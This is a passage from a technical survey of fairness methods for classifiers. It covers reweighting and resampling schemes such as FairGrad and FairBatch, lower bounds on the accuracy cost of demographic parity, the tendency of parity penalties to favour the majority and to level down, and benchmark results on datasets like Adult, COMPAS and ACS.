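An example's weight becomes negative when $\lambda$ exceeds its group's share of the data, so for a 10% group this happens once $\lambda$ passes 0.1. Setting negative weights to zero avoids this but can make parity unreachable.

In the lending example, the classifier makes no mistakes, so its weighted error is zero whatever the weights. With positive weights the error can't go any lower, so the 40-point gap stays. The same is true of any network large enough to fit every training label, because its gap on the training data equals the gap in the labels. Only a negative weight, which rewards mistakes in a cell, can change the gap.

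*FairGrad* proves a similar result for accuracy parity, which requires every group to have the same overall error rate. Suppose the most accurate fair model has an error rate of 20% in both groups, and an unfair model has 10% in one and 15% in the other. The unfair model is better for both groups, so it has the lower weighted error under any positive weights. Training can reach the fair model only if one of the weights is negative.

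When the loss counts mistakes, giving an example a negative weight has the same effect as flipping its label and making the weight positive. Suppose a bad borrower in group 0 has a weight of −0.5. Approving them lowers the total loss by 0.5 compared with rejecting them, just as it would if they were labelled a good borrower with a weight of +0.5. Reweighting with a multiplier large enough to make the weights negative therefore amounts to flipping the labels of a whole cell, whereas Kamiran and Calders's massaging method flips only those of a few people near the decision boundary.

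The equivalence breaks down for cross-entropy. Here is the gradient on the logit of that bad borrower, before dividing by the batch size.

| Score | Weight of −0.5 | Relabelled, weight of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | −0.495 | −0.005 |

Relabelling a declined applicant as approved and giving that applicant a negative weight both push the score up. Relabelling pushes hardest when the score is low and stops as the score approaches 1. A negative weight barely moves a confidently declined applicant, then pushes harder as the score rises, and the loss falls without limit. This resembles the collapse that Bendekgey and Sudderth found with signed penalties. Similar applicants with positive weights can hold the score back, and so can the multiplier, which falls once the gap reverses.

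Negative weights can also overshoot parity. In the lending example, the best classifier stays the same until $\lambda$ reaches 0.5. Just above that value, it makes every mistake that has a negative weight, declining all the good borrowers in group A and approving all the bad ones in group B. The gap goes from 40 points in favour of A to 100 points in favour of B. A penalty on the absolute gap would stop at parity, because it starts to rise again when the gap changes sign.

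### FairBatch

Drawing some examples more often has the same average effect as giving them larger weights. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) therefore leaves the loss unchanged and adjusts how often each cell appears in the batches. A developer can add it to existing code by replacing the line that selects batches.

For demographic parity, FairBatch controls two sampling rates. After each pass through the data, or after a set number of updates, it uses the whole training set to compare how strongly the model favours approval in each group, separately for people with favourable and unfavourable labels. It then finds the label with the larger difference between groups and changes one sampling rate by a small fixed step, to draw more examples with favourable labels, or fewer with unfavourable ones, from the group with fewer approvals. Roh and colleagues chose the step size, between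 0.0001 and 0.05, by cross-validation.

FairBatch targets a condition that guarantees parity but is stricter than parity. When the four cells are the same size, this condition requires the classifier to make mistakes equally often on good and bad borrowers within each group. The approval-rate formula then gives $R_s=\tfrac12$ for both groups, so the condition allows only one of the many approval rates at which parity could hold.

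In real data, cells are rarely the same size. When the sizes differ, the condition is that the share of the group the model wrongly declines and the share it correctly declines must each match across groups. Parity requires only that the sum of the two shares match. Of the ways to close the gap in the lending example with the fewest errors, only approving two bad borrowers in group B meets the stricter condition, because the others wrongly decline someone in A and nobody in B.

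Roh and colleagues prove that the sampling rate converges to the right value when there is only one rate to adjust, as for equal opportunity. The proof does not cover demographic parity, which has two. Because a sampling rate cannot be negative, FairBatch can at most stop drawing from a cell, and it cannot relabel its examples. If a model fits its training data perfectly, changing the sampling rates would not change the gap.

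The FairBatch parity experiments used logistic regression, which is too simple to memorise the data, so this limit matters less. They compared FairBatch with unweighted training and with Kamiran and Calders's fixed weights, using ten random starts and batches of 1,000 on Adult and 200 on COMPAS. Sex is the sensitive attribute in the real data. Each cell of the table shows accuracy and then the largest distance between a group's approval rate and the overall rate, both in percent.

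| Data | Unweighted | Fixed weights | FairBatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 88.5 / 25.7 | 85.7 / 16.4 | 79.4 / 4.0 |
| COMPAS | 68.1 / 19.2 | 68.5 / 10.3 | 68.1 / 3.6 |
| Adult | 84.5 / 12.5 | 83.5 / 5.2 | 82.3 / 1.0 |

Because men outnumber women by about two to one in the Adult dataset, the distances of 12.5 and 1.0 correspond to parity gaps of roughly 19 and 1.5 points. On the real datasets, the fixed weights removed about half of the gap, and FairBatch removed most of it.

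On COMPAS this did not seem to reduce accuracy, though the distance varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On the artificial data FairBatch lost nine points of accuracy. A developer who wants to lose less accuracy can have the program change the sampling rates only when the measured difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

### Favouring people near the decision boundary

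FairGrad and FairBatch treat everyone in a cell alike. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* that this leaves many people close to the threshold, where small differences between the training data and new data can change the decisions they receive and reopen the gap. Their method gives more weight to the people closest to the threshold.

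Reweighting gives each combination of group and label a weight based on the model's predictions, where Kamiran and Calders use labels. To update a weight, the program takes the number of people in the group who would receive the prediction matching that label if predictions were unrelated to group, divides it by the number who actually receive it, and multiplies the current weight by the result. In the batch of eight, the model approves four applicants, three in group 1 and one in group 0, while an even split would approve two in each. The weights for favourable labels are therefore multiplied by 2/3 in group 1 and 2 in group 0, and the weights for unfavourable labels by 2 in group 1 and 2/3 in group 0. A smoothing constant keeps these factors from changing the weights too abruptly.

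The program then shares out the cell's weight among its members in proportion to

$$e^{-\kappa\,|p-0.5|},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the method favours people near the threshold. At $\kappa=3$, someone at 0.5 gets 3.3 times the weight of someone at 0.9. The cell's total does not change, so this step only moves weight from confident cases to borderline ones. All the weights stay positive.

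Hu and colleagues compared the method with several others on three datasets. The sensitive attribute was sex for Adult and the artificial data, and race for COMPAS. One of the other methods, label bias correction (Jiang and Nachum, 2020), retrains the model many times and adjusts the cell weights after each round. The table shows accuracy and then the parity gap, in percent.

| Data | Unweighted | Fixed weights | FairBatch | Label bias correction | Adaptive priority |
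|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.50 / 16.33 | 83.41 / 8.04 | 82.33 / 1.18 | 82.35 / 1.01 | 82.31 / 0.14 |
| COMPAS | 68.58 / 20.45 | 68.55 / 15.77 | 68.13 / 2.63 | 68.74 / 1.27 | 68.50 / 1.15 |
| Artificial data | 83.56 / 26.50 | 82.38 / 13.22 | 81.59 / 6.03 | 80.36 / 0.06 | 80.38 / 0.09 |

Adaptive priority's advantage is clearest on Adult, where its gap rose only from 0.02 points on the training data to 0.14 on the test data. FairBatch's gap rose from 0.39 to 1.18, and label bias correction's from 0.01 to 1.01. On the other two datasets, label bias correction did about as well as adaptive priority, but label bias correction is slow. In Roh and colleagues' parity test on their own artificial data, it needed 16,000 passes through the data, while FairBatch needed 450.

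The figure of 0.14 points is suspiciously small. Hu and colleagues' version of Adult has 48,842 people, and even if all of them were in the test set, a model with no true gap would show a gap of about 0.3 points on average by chance. The repeated runs varied by only 0.03 points, perhaps because they all used the same test set.

The method's two settings may also have been tuned to the test data. Hu and colleagues say they chose them by cross-validation on the training set, but they also plot test results for many combinations of settings, and the smallest gap they plot for the artificial data is 0.09, the same as in the table. The results support the idea that weighting borderline cases helps fairness carry over to new people, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

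### How the two kinds of update compare

With the same $\lambda$, the additive penalty and the reweighted loss add different amounts to the gradient on one logit. The absolute penalty adds $\lambda/n_s$ times $p(1-p)$, as calculated earlier. When the batch has the same group shares as the data, the weights in the table of cells add $\lambda/n_s$ times the size of the error in the score, $|p-y|$. Both methods push scores up in the group with fewer approvals and down in the other. The table below leaves out the shared factor $\lambda/n_s$.

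| Score | Additive penalty | Reweighting, repaid | Reweighting, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlike the penalty, reweighting depends on the label, and it pushes hardest where the model is confident and wrong. If someone in group 0 repaid but has a score of 0.01, reweighting pushes that score up 100 times as hard as the penalty does. If someone with the same score defaulted, the two pushes are nearly identical.

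This is an advantage when the labels are right, because reweighting acts most strongly on good borrowers to whom the model has wrongly given low scores. The drawback is that if someone in group 0 defaulted but has a score of 0.99, cross-entropy pushes the score down hard, and reweighting cancels part of that correction. With $\lambda$ at half the group's share, it cancels half. The additive penalty leaves almost all of the correction in place.

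On average, the two methods are more similar than they look in the table. Suppose the scores are accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people in a group with a score of 0.3 repay. Averaging the two reweighting columns in those proportions gives $p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$, which is twice the additive push. Near an accurate unpenalised model, reweighting therefore moves the network in the same direction as an absolute penalty with twice the $\lambda$. The two methods diverge as training moves the scores away from the true probabilities, or if the network starts to memorise individual labels.

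The two methods also stop pushing scores under different conditions. For someone in group 0 who defaulted, the additive penalty outweighs cross-entropy only while their score is below $1-\pi_0/\lambda$, because the penalty's push fades as the score approaches 1. A negative weight has no such limit, but FairGrad's multiplier keeps changing until the groups' decision rates match, whereas a surrogate gap can reach zero before they do.

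Hu and colleagues' comparison includes three methods that add a fairness term or constraint to training, among them Chuang and Mroueh's Fair Mixup. On Adult, these three had accuracies of 81.9% to 82.5% and gaps of about 1.5 points, close to FairBatch's 82.3% and 1.2 points. On COMPAS, the covariance constraint from Zafar and colleagues left a gap of 5.4 points at 68.5% accuracy, compared with FairBatch's 2.6 points at 68.1%. The comparison reports each method at only one setting, so these differences could come from tuning. The covariance constraint is also a loose surrogate, so it represents penalties on scores poorly.

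Like the penalty, reweighting encourages the network to infer the sensitive attribute. The reweighted loss favours different approval thresholds for the two groups, and the network can apply them only if it can distinguish the groups. Lohaus and colleagues measured a rise in recoverable group information under an additive penalty, and the same could therefore happen with reweighting.

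## What accuracy must parity cost, and which group bears the change?

Parity may reduce accuracy even when a developer picks a good surrogate, corrects for small batches and tunes $\lambda$ well. If groups have different rates of favourable labels, a classifier that approves them at the same rate cannot match every label.

### The minimum cost for a perfect classifier

Suppose 600 people in group 1 and 300 in group 0 apply for loans, and 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 would repay. A perfect classifier approves 180 people in group 1 and 30 in group 0, so its parity gap is 20 points.

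Each mistake changes a group's number of approvals by one. If group $s$ has a label rate $b_s$ (its share of favourable labels) and an approval rate $R_s$, its error rate $e_s$ therefore satisfies

$$e_s \ge |R_s-b_s| .$$

Under parity both groups have the same approval rate $r$. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives

$$\text{overall error}\;\ge\;\pi_1|r-b_1|+\pi_0|r-b_0| .$$

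The table shows the fewest mistakes possible at several common approval rates.

| Common approval rate | Mistakes in group 1 | Mistakes in group 0 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 23.3% | 40 | 40 | 8.9% |
| 20% | 60 | 30 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 120 | 0 | 13.3% |

The cheapest solution leaves group 1 alone and raises group 0's approval rate from 10% to 30%. One point of approval rate is six people in group 1 but only three in group 0, so moving the larger group costs twice as much. The general formula is

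$$\text{overall error}\;\ge\;\min(\pi_1,\pi_0)\,|b_1-b_0| ,$$

which here is one third of 20 points, or about 6.7 points. In Fairlearn's ten-person example, the groups are equal in size and their label rates differ by 40 points. The formula gives 20%, which matches the two mistakes in ten found earlier.

All 60 mistakes are in group 0, where the classifier approves people who would default. Two thirds of the approved applicants in that group would default, while everyone approved in group 1 would repay.

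Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result. For any classifier that satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in label rates:

$$e_0+e_1\ge|b_1-b_0| .$$

The proof applies the inequality above to each group, then uses the fact that the distance from $b_1$ to $b_0$ can't exceed the distance from $b_1$ to $r$ plus the distance from $r$ to $b_0$. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the difference between $b_1$ and $b_0$. The proof makes no assumption about the features or the type of model. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) contrasts demographic parity with accuracy parity, which a perfect classifier satisfies whatever the label rates are.

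Zhao and Gordon's sum of error rates counts both groups equally, and they point out that overall error can stay small while a minority has a large error rate. If group 0 were 1% of the applicants, the smallest loss of overall accuracy that achieves parity would be 0.2 points, but group 0's error rate would still be 20%.

Closing only part of the gap requires a smaller loss of accuracy. If the classifier may keep a gap of $g$, both bounds use the difference in label rates minus $g$. Allowing a gap of 5 points in the loan example lowers the minimum error from 6.7% to 5%.

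### Why an imperfect classifier can lose less, or more

The bound applies to total error, which includes the mistakes an imperfect classifier already makes. Suppose the lender in the same example can only sort applicants into rough bands.

| Group | People | Chance of repaying | Decision without parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% | Approve |
| 1 | 480 | 15% | Decline |
| 0 | 60 | 40% | Decline |
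| 0 | 240 | 2.5% | Decline |

The label rates are still 30% and 10%. The classifier is expected to make 114 mistakes, an error rate of 12.7%, and it approves 20% of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Approving the 60 people in group 0 with a 40% chance of repaying achieves parity with the fewest added mistakes. This fixes 24 mistakes and creates 36 new ones, so the error rate rises by 1.3 points, to 14%. A perfect classifier would lose 6.7 points of accuracy, because it has no doubtful cases and every decision it changed would add a mistake.

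Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult shows the same pattern. In their data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had positive labels, and men were 67.3% of the sample, so any classifier that reaches parity must have an error rate of at least 6.4%. Their network without a fairness term had an error rate of 15.7% and a parity gap of 18.9 points. They then added adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. This cut the gap to 3.2 points and raised the error rate to 16.6%. With ten times the weight on the adversary, the gap fell only to 2.8 points, while the error rate rose to 20.1%.

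An imperfect classifier can also lose more accuracy under parity than the bound. In an example from Rychener and colleagues, two groups both have a label rate of 50%, so the bound is zero. In a lending version of the example, 20% of each group has a guarantor. In group 1, 90% of people with a guarantor repay, as do 40% of those without one. In group 0, the figures are 30% and 55%. The most accurate classifier approves people with a guarantor in group 1 and people without one in group 0, so it approves 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 0.

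If the groups are the same size, this classifier has an error rate of 38%. The best parity classifier that treats identical applicants alike approves only those with the feature and has an error rate of 46%. Filling group 0's 20% with randomly chosen people who lack the feature would lower the error rate to 41%. The accuracy lost to parity depends on how well the features predict the label in each group, which can't be determined from the label rates alone.

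### Parity penalties lean towards the majority

In the 900-applicant example, parity moved the smaller group to the larger group's rate. *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) proves that this happens with any number of groups, provided one group makes up more than half the data. The theorem assumes that the features and the group together determine the label and that the training program can choose any classifier. At exact parity, every group then receives favourable predictions at the majority group's label rate.

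The common rate that loses the least accuracy is the weighted median of the groups' label rates. At least half the population belongs to groups with rates at or below this median, and at least half to groups with rates at or above it. If one group has more than half the population, its rate is the median. Otherwise, the median is the rate of a group between the highest and lowest. For example, if three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population and have label rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, the median is 20%.

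When a classifier only has to bring the gap below $g$, the theorem limits how far any group's approval rate can be from the majority's label rate. For two groups and yes-or-no predictions, the limit works out at

$$\frac{2\pi}{2\pi-1}\,g ,$$

where $\pi$ is the majority's share. With a share of two thirds and a gap of 5 points, this is 20 points. That is too loose to be useful in the loan example, where the label rates are only 20 points apart. The cheapest classifier there actually keeps group 1 at 30% and moves group 0 to 25%.

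Lei and colleagues prove weaker versions for penalties based on mutual information, chi-square dependence and maximal correlation. These versions limit only the average distance from the majority's rate across the population, so a small group could still be far from it. Lei and colleagues also extend the results to labels that the features do not fully determine, if each combination of features changes the chance of a favourable label by the same factor in every group. They could not check this condition on their datasets, and their analysis does not cover cross-entropy.

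For an imperfect classifier, decisions usually change in both groups. The approval thresholds derived earlier shift by $\lambda/(2\pi_s)$ in group $s$, so if the groups have shares of one third and two thirds, the smaller group's threshold moves twice as far. The number of decisions that change in each group then depends on how many people are near its threshold.

Lei and colleagues resampled COMPAS and Adult so that one group made up 80% of the data. This majority was non-white defendants in COMPAS and men in Adult. The table shows results, in percentages, for a neural network with no fairness term, with a penalty on a smoothed estimate of the gap, and with the same penalty plus a remedy explained below. The favourable prediction is "will not reoffend" in COMPAS and "high income" in Adult.

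| Data | Training | Accuracy | Majority's favourable rate | Minority's favourable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | No fairness term | 68.0 | 46.0 | 74.7 |
| COMPAS | Penalty | 66.8 | 46.3 | 49.0 |
| COMPAS | Penalty and remedy | 66.0 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| Adult | No fairness term | 85.1 | 26.0 | 7.7 |
| Adult | Penalty | 83.2 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Adult | Penalty and remedy | 82.5 | 16.6 | 15.4 |

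In both datasets, the penalty moved the smaller group's rate of favourable predictions almost all the way to the larger group's, which hardly changed. This tripled the rate for women in Adult and cut it by a third for white defendants in COMPAS, while non-white defendants gained almost nothing. The COMPAS test set had only about 150 white defendants, so their rates are uncertain by about four percentage points, but the drop was more than 25. Logistic regression with a different penalty gave similar results.

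Overall accuracy can hide a large change in one group's predictions. In a test on CelebA photographs, a network had to predict a person's sex, with blond hair as the sensitive attribute, and 80% of the photographs showed blond people. Adding a mutual-information penalty raised the share of non-blond people labelled female from 57.3% to 98.8%, so nearly every non-blond man must have received the wrong label. Lei and colleagues report that overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

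Some of this bias may exist before anyone adds a penalty. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training on unbalanced data can produce "stereotypical" predictors that neglect features specific to the minority, and proves a lower bound on the extra training needed to correct this.

### A remedy that guards against the worst mix of groups

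Lei and colleagues' remedy is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which means training for the worst case among several plausible versions of the data. Here, the versions differ in the groups' shares. Training alternates between two updates:

1. The program updates the network to lower the prediction loss plus the parity penalty, weighting each group's prediction loss by its current assumed share.
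2. It raises the assumed share of the group with the higher loss, while keeping the shares close to the true ones.

A group with most of the errors therefore gains weight until the penalty for changing the shares prevents further increases. If the shares could change freely, training would aim to minimize the worst-off group's error. In the loan example, the common rate would be 20%, halfway between the label rates, and each group would have an error rate of 10%, the lowest that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows for the worse-off group. Protecting the smaller group in this way would raise the overall error from 6.7% to 10%.

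The results in the table are close to the midpoints, which are about 60% for COMPAS and 17% for Adult. The remedy lowered accuracy by at most one further point, and the gaps stayed small. But a midpoint is not always better for the people involved. In COMPAS, the remedy raised both groups' rates of favourable predictions compared with the penalty alone. In Adult, it lowered both, and women's rate fell from 22.7% to 15.4%. A developer who wants to help women in that dataset would do better with the ordinary penalty.

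Lei and colleagues also tested federated learning, in which several organisations (clients) train one shared network without pooling their data. They split Adult among four clients of 3,000 people each. The first client's data were mostly of one sex, and the other three clients' data were mostly of the other. Without a fairness term, accuracy was 82.5% for the first client and 90.3% for the rest. A parity penalty cut the first client's accuracy to 74.8% but the others' only to 89.9%. The first client could reach 79.0% by training its own penalised network, so it had no reason to join. The remedy raised its accuracy in the shared network to 79.3%, but its parity gap also rose from 2.2 to 4.1 points, which may explain part of the gain.

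The paper describes the first client's data as 80% female, but the accuracies suggest it is 80% male. In Zhao and Gordon's baseline for Adult, the error rate was about 19.5% for men and 8% for women, which implies an accuracy of about 83% for a client with 80% men and 90% for one with 80% women. In either case, the client whose data differs from the others' loses the same amount of accuracy.

### Networks that reach parity by inferring the group

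The most accurate parity classifier uses a different threshold for each group, and *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends this result to biased training data. A network that doesn't receive the sensitive attribute can only apply different thresholds if it infers the attribute from other features. Lohaus and colleagues found that the attribute was easier to recover from their penalised image networks, and they also tested whether the networks used it in their decisions.

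Researchers trained a separate network with two outputs, $f(x)$ to predict the label and $g(x)$ to predict the sensitive attribute. They then looked for numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ that made the rule "approve if $f(x)+a_1g(x)+a_2>0$" reproduce the penalised network's decisions. This rule adjusts an ordinary prediction for the person's apparent group. For a network that predicted "attractive" under a penalty on the gap between men and women, the rule agreed with the penalised network about as often as another penalised network trained from a different random start. Subtracting the group output from the penalised network's output also recovered the decisions of an unpenalised network.

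This allowed Lohaus and colleagues to test how decisions would change if a person appeared to belong to the other group. They replaced each person's $g(x)$ with the median value for the other sex. For the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of decisions, whereas retraining with a different random start changed only about 7%. For networks trained on massaged labels, the replacement changed up to 35%. For "smiling", where the penalty cut the gap only from 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed, and they could not distinguish different treatment from random variation.

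The swap test applies to an approximation of the penalised network, and retrained networks disagree with each other, so the test can't show that a particular person received a different decision because of their sex. Lohaus and colleagues also say that their results apply to some fairness methods on some datasets. Still, the 30% figure is strong evidence that those networks treated men and women differently.

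The explicit two-output rule was also better at reaching strict limits. When the target was an 80% cut in the gap, the penalty met it on one of eight prediction tasks, while the two-output rule met it on all eight. The two outputs can be merged into one, which gives a network with the same structure as a penalised one, so an auditor can't tell from the structure whether a network adjusts for group.

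One possible response is to remove information about the attribute from the network's internal features. Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, combine the absolute penalty with an adversary that predicts the attribute from those features, and train the features to make its predictions fail. If the features contain no information about the group, the network cannot apply a separate threshold to each group. Lohaus and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically lose more accuracy for the same reduction in the gap.

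### When parity corrects the labels

All the accuracy losses so far are measured against the recorded labels. In Rychener and colleagues' example with biased records, parity raised the error from 35% to 40% against the recorded labels but lowered it from 40% to 30% against the true labels. The difference comes from strong applicants in group 0, who make up a quarter of the population and whose decisions parity changes from "decline" to "approve".

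Parity changes the decision for these applicants, a quarter of the population, from decline to approve. In the records, 40% of them succeed, so approving them is wrong 60% of the time and declining them is wrong 40% of the time. If the records were right, parity would add 20 points of error for these applicants, or 5 points overall. But 70% actually succeed, so parity removes 40 points of error for them, or 10 points overall. Parity improves true accuracy whenever more than half of these applicants would succeed.

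Rychener and colleagues prove a general condition under which parity does not reduce accuracy. If the true chances of success have the same distribution in both groups and the best classifier is unique, that classifier satisfies parity without any penalty.

Data with correct labels can still mislead through selection bias, when some people are missing. Suppose that half of each group would repay, and a fair classifier approves exactly those people. If half of group 0's good borrowers are missing from the data, the same classifier approves only a third of the group 0 members who remain, so the measured gap is 17 points. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves that the gap measured on such data need not approach zero even for a model that recovers the original fair distribution. A penalty that forces this gap to zero would therefore overcorrect.

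### When parity hands out random scores

In a second example from Rychener and colleagues, parity makes predictions worse without making them fairer in any useful sense. An employer predicts job candidates' skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, to set salaries. For candidates aged up to 40, skill equals their college grade, rescaled to that range. For older candidates, skill equals their work experience, which the employer doesn't observe. Grades and experience are unrelated, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two age groups are equally skilled.

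The most accurate predictor gives each younger candidate their grade and every older candidate 0.5. This violates parity in the strict sense, because the groups' score distributions differ. The most accurate predictor that satisfies parity gives everyone

$$\tfrac12+p_1\left(x-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $x$ is the candidate's grade and $p_1$ is the share of younger candidates. If half the candidates are younger, scores run from 0.25 to 0.75 in both groups. But for older candidates, the grade has nothing to do with skill, so their salaries amount to a lottery. The mean squared error also rises, from 0.042 to 0.0625, and it rises by the same amount in each age group.

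The lottery comes from matching the whole distribution of scores. Both groups' mean scores are 0.5 before any penalty, so a penalty on mean scores would not change the accurate predictor. A kernel penalty such as MMD would push towards the lottery. A better remedy is to collect data on work experience, which would make the predictions both accurate and equally distributed.

### Levelling down

The COMPAS results are an example of levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. The parity gap measures only a difference, so refusals in one group can reduce the penalty as much as approvals in the other. The lower bound suggests that a perfect classifier loses the least accuracy in reaching parity when it changes its decisions for the smaller group. It therefore levels up if that group has the lower label rate and levels down if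 it has the higher one.

If the label rates in the loan example were swapped, 10% of the 600 applicants in the larger group would repay, and 30% of the 300 in the smaller one. The way to reach parity with the fewest errors would then be to decline 60 good borrowers in the smaller group. No additional applicants in the larger group would get loans as a result.

The Oxford Internet Institute discusses a similar case in bail decisions, where equalising risk scores across groups means relabelling low-risk defendants as high-risk. Some of them lose the chance to await trial at home, with no benefit to the disadvantaged group.

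The levelling-down objection comes from political philosophy. Lang's *Levelling down revisited* explains that Derek Parfit raised it against telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. On that view, lowering the better-off to the level of the worse-off removes something bad even when it benefits nobody, which many people find hard to accept. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi note that researchers have typically linked group fairness criteria to egalitarianism, so the objection also applies to parity.

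The standard reply to the levelling down objection is that equality is one value among several. Levelling down is then better in one respect but usually worse overall, because the losses outweigh the gain in equality. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that this reply is inadequate against a second form of the objection, that egalitarians must sometimes say we *ought* to reduce inequality even though it makes no one better off. In a training loss, weighing equality against other values amounts to choosing $\lambda$. At any positive $\lambda$, some refusals that help nobody can still lower the total loss.

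Another reply is to object to unequal approval rates because they result from unjust treatment, such as biased records or past exclusion, rather than because inequality is bad in itself. This avoids Parfit's objection, but it is a reason to correct the injustice, not to refuse loans to people who would repay them.

The objection is also weaker when the number of favourable decisions is fixed. If a college has 500 places, turning down one applicant frees a place for another, so lowering one group's admission rate raises another's. Loans and risk scores usually have no such limit, and the penalties described here don't impose one.

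A more practical reply is to replace the penalty on the gap with a minimum approval rate for every group. In the example with swapped label rates, a minimum of 30% would raise the larger group's rate and leave the smaller group's unchanged. It would also approve 120 people who would default, which raises the error to 13.3%, twice the error from levelling down. Some of those borrowers would be worse off with a loan they can't repay, so a higher approval rate does not always improve people's welfare. Slack and colleagues' one-sided term has a similar aim, though it doesn't stop at a chosen rate.

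The parity gap alone doesn't show whether a penalty levelled up or levelled down. Lei and colleagues' penalty left similar gaps on Adult and COMPAS, 2.3 and 2.7 points, but the separate approval rates show that it helped the minority in one dataset and hurt it in the other. A developer should therefore compare each group's approval rate with its rate under the unpenalised model.

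## What do experiments show about fairness and accuracy?

The smallest loss of accuracy possible under parity depends on how well the features predict the label in each group, so a developer has to find it by experiment. The largest set of experiments on penalties is the benchmark by Han and colleagues, with 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets. Ten of the datasets are tables of records, and four are tasks on face photographs.

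The experiments compared an unpenalised network with five methods. Three are penalties: Chuang and Mroueh's gap penalty, HSIC and Kamishima's prejudice remover. The other two are forms of adversarial training. In the ordinary form, an adversary network predicts the sensitive attribute from the main network's prediction alone. In LAFTR, the adversary uses the main network's internal features, which must also contain enough information to reconstruct the input.

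### Datasets with little or no gap

Han and colleagues first trained networks without a penalty ten times on each dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent and the parity gap in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs after the ± sign. "Constant answer" is the accuracy from giving everyone the more common label, calculated from the label shares. ACS is the American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau.

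| Dataset | Accuracy | Constant answer | Gap by sex | Gap by race or age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67.1 | 54.6 | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 16.8 ± 3.5 (race) |
| ACS income | 82.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 9.8 ± 0.4 (race) |
| ACS travel time | 66.4 | 51.5 | 8.6 ± 0.5 | 9.6 ± 0.7 (race) |
| ACS public coverage | 71.9 | 63.3 | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 0.5 ± 0.3 (race) |
| ACS employment | 81.6 | 54.3 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 1.4 ± 0.4 (race) |
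| ACS mobility | 76.8 | 76.5 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 (race) |
| KDDCensus (income) | 94.9 | 93.7 | 3.6 ± 1.6 | 1.4 ± 1.2 (race) |
| German credit | 75.4 | 70.0 | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 12.2 ± 6.0 (age) |
| Bank marketing | 91.2 | 88.5 | – | 10.9 ± 4.3 (age) |
| CelebA, "attractive" | 78.2 | 51.3 | 52.4 ± 1.3 | 41.9 ± 1.0 (age) |
| CelebA, "wavy hair" | 82.5 | 68.1 | 33.9 ± 1.4 | 10.3 ± 0.7 (age) |
| CelebA, "smiling" | 90.0 | 51.7 | 14.1 ± 1.1 | 5.9 ± 0.8 (age) |
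| UTKFace, age | 83.3 | 53.5 | 25.7 ± 1.9 | 23.3 ± 1.7 (race) |

The demographic parity gap is large and steady on Adult, ACS income, ACS travel time and the photographs. On ACS employment, public coverage and mobility, the unpenalised network already has almost no gap, so nearly any method would appear to achieve parity. On mobility, the network is also only 0.3 points more accurate than always giving the same answer, so it has almost no accuracy to lose when a penalty is added.

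The gaps in the German credit and bank marketing data are large on average but vary so much between runs that Han and colleagues call them unstable. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the German data. The 1,000 records date from 1973 to 1975, and encoding errors make it impossible to recover an applicant's sex accurately, so a gap by sex in these data means little. Cruz and Hardt also avoid COMPAS because of biased measurements and features that leak the outcome.

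### How the methods ranked

HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It did especially well on tabular data and less well on photographs. The gap penalty and the prejudice remover also gave usable trade-offs, but the results of ordinary adversarial training showed no consistent pattern.

The ranking is less reliable than one would expect from the number of runs. To put every dataset on one plot, Han and colleagues divided each model's accuracy and gap by those of the unpenalised network. The pooled tabular results include the ACS mobility task, where the unpenalised network's gap by race is 0.11 points with a standard deviation of 0.17. A chance difference of 0.17 points on that task therefore counts as a change of about 150%.

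Relative accuracy is also hard to compare across datasets. A network that gave everyone the same answer would have no demographic parity gap, and it would keep 99% of the unpenalised accuracy on KDDCensus but 71% on ACS income. A model with 95% relative accuracy could therefore be worse than a constant answer on KDDCensus and very good on ACS income. In Liu and colleagues' separate comparison, neither HSIC nor the mean difference was consistently better, so the evidence for HSIC as a general first choice is moderate at best.

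### How well the weight controls the result

Across 13,110 runs, a larger weight usually gave a smaller gap for every method except ordinary adversarial training. The useful range of weights depends heavily on the method. For HSIC, which is numerically much smaller than the gap penalty, Han and colleagues tried weights from 50 to 1,000.

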